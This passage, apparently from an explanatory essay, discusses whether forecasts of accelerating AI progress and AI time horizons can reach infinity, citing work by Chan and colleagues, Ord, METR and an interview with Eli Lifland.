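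The example from Chan and colleagues has the same feature. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, and if the calculation continues, software becomes infinitely good after about 19 months. They use only the first result, and say the second is impossible because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. A formula can be useful for a while even if it eventually gives an impossible answer. But the obstacles this one leaves out matter more as the steps get shorter, so its prediction for the sixth month is more reliable than its prediction for the seventeenth.

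Some measures of AI could reach infinity without anything impossible happening. AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with the AI 2027 co-author Eli Lifland, covers when AI time horizons will become infinite. Ord compares the time horizon to the average time between failures, which is infinite for a machine that never fails. Similarly, an AI with an infinite time horizon would do the kinds of tasks in METR's tests with perfect reliability, however long they are. It could still be bad at learning from a few examples or coming up with original ideas.

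Accelerating growth doesn't necessarily lead to infinity either. If an AI's abilities grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the rate kept rising by 10 points a month, those abilities would still be finite on every future date. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. If those times kept falling, that would be evidence that the loop was getting faster, but forecasters would still need to know how short a cycle can get to predict how long the acceleration would last.
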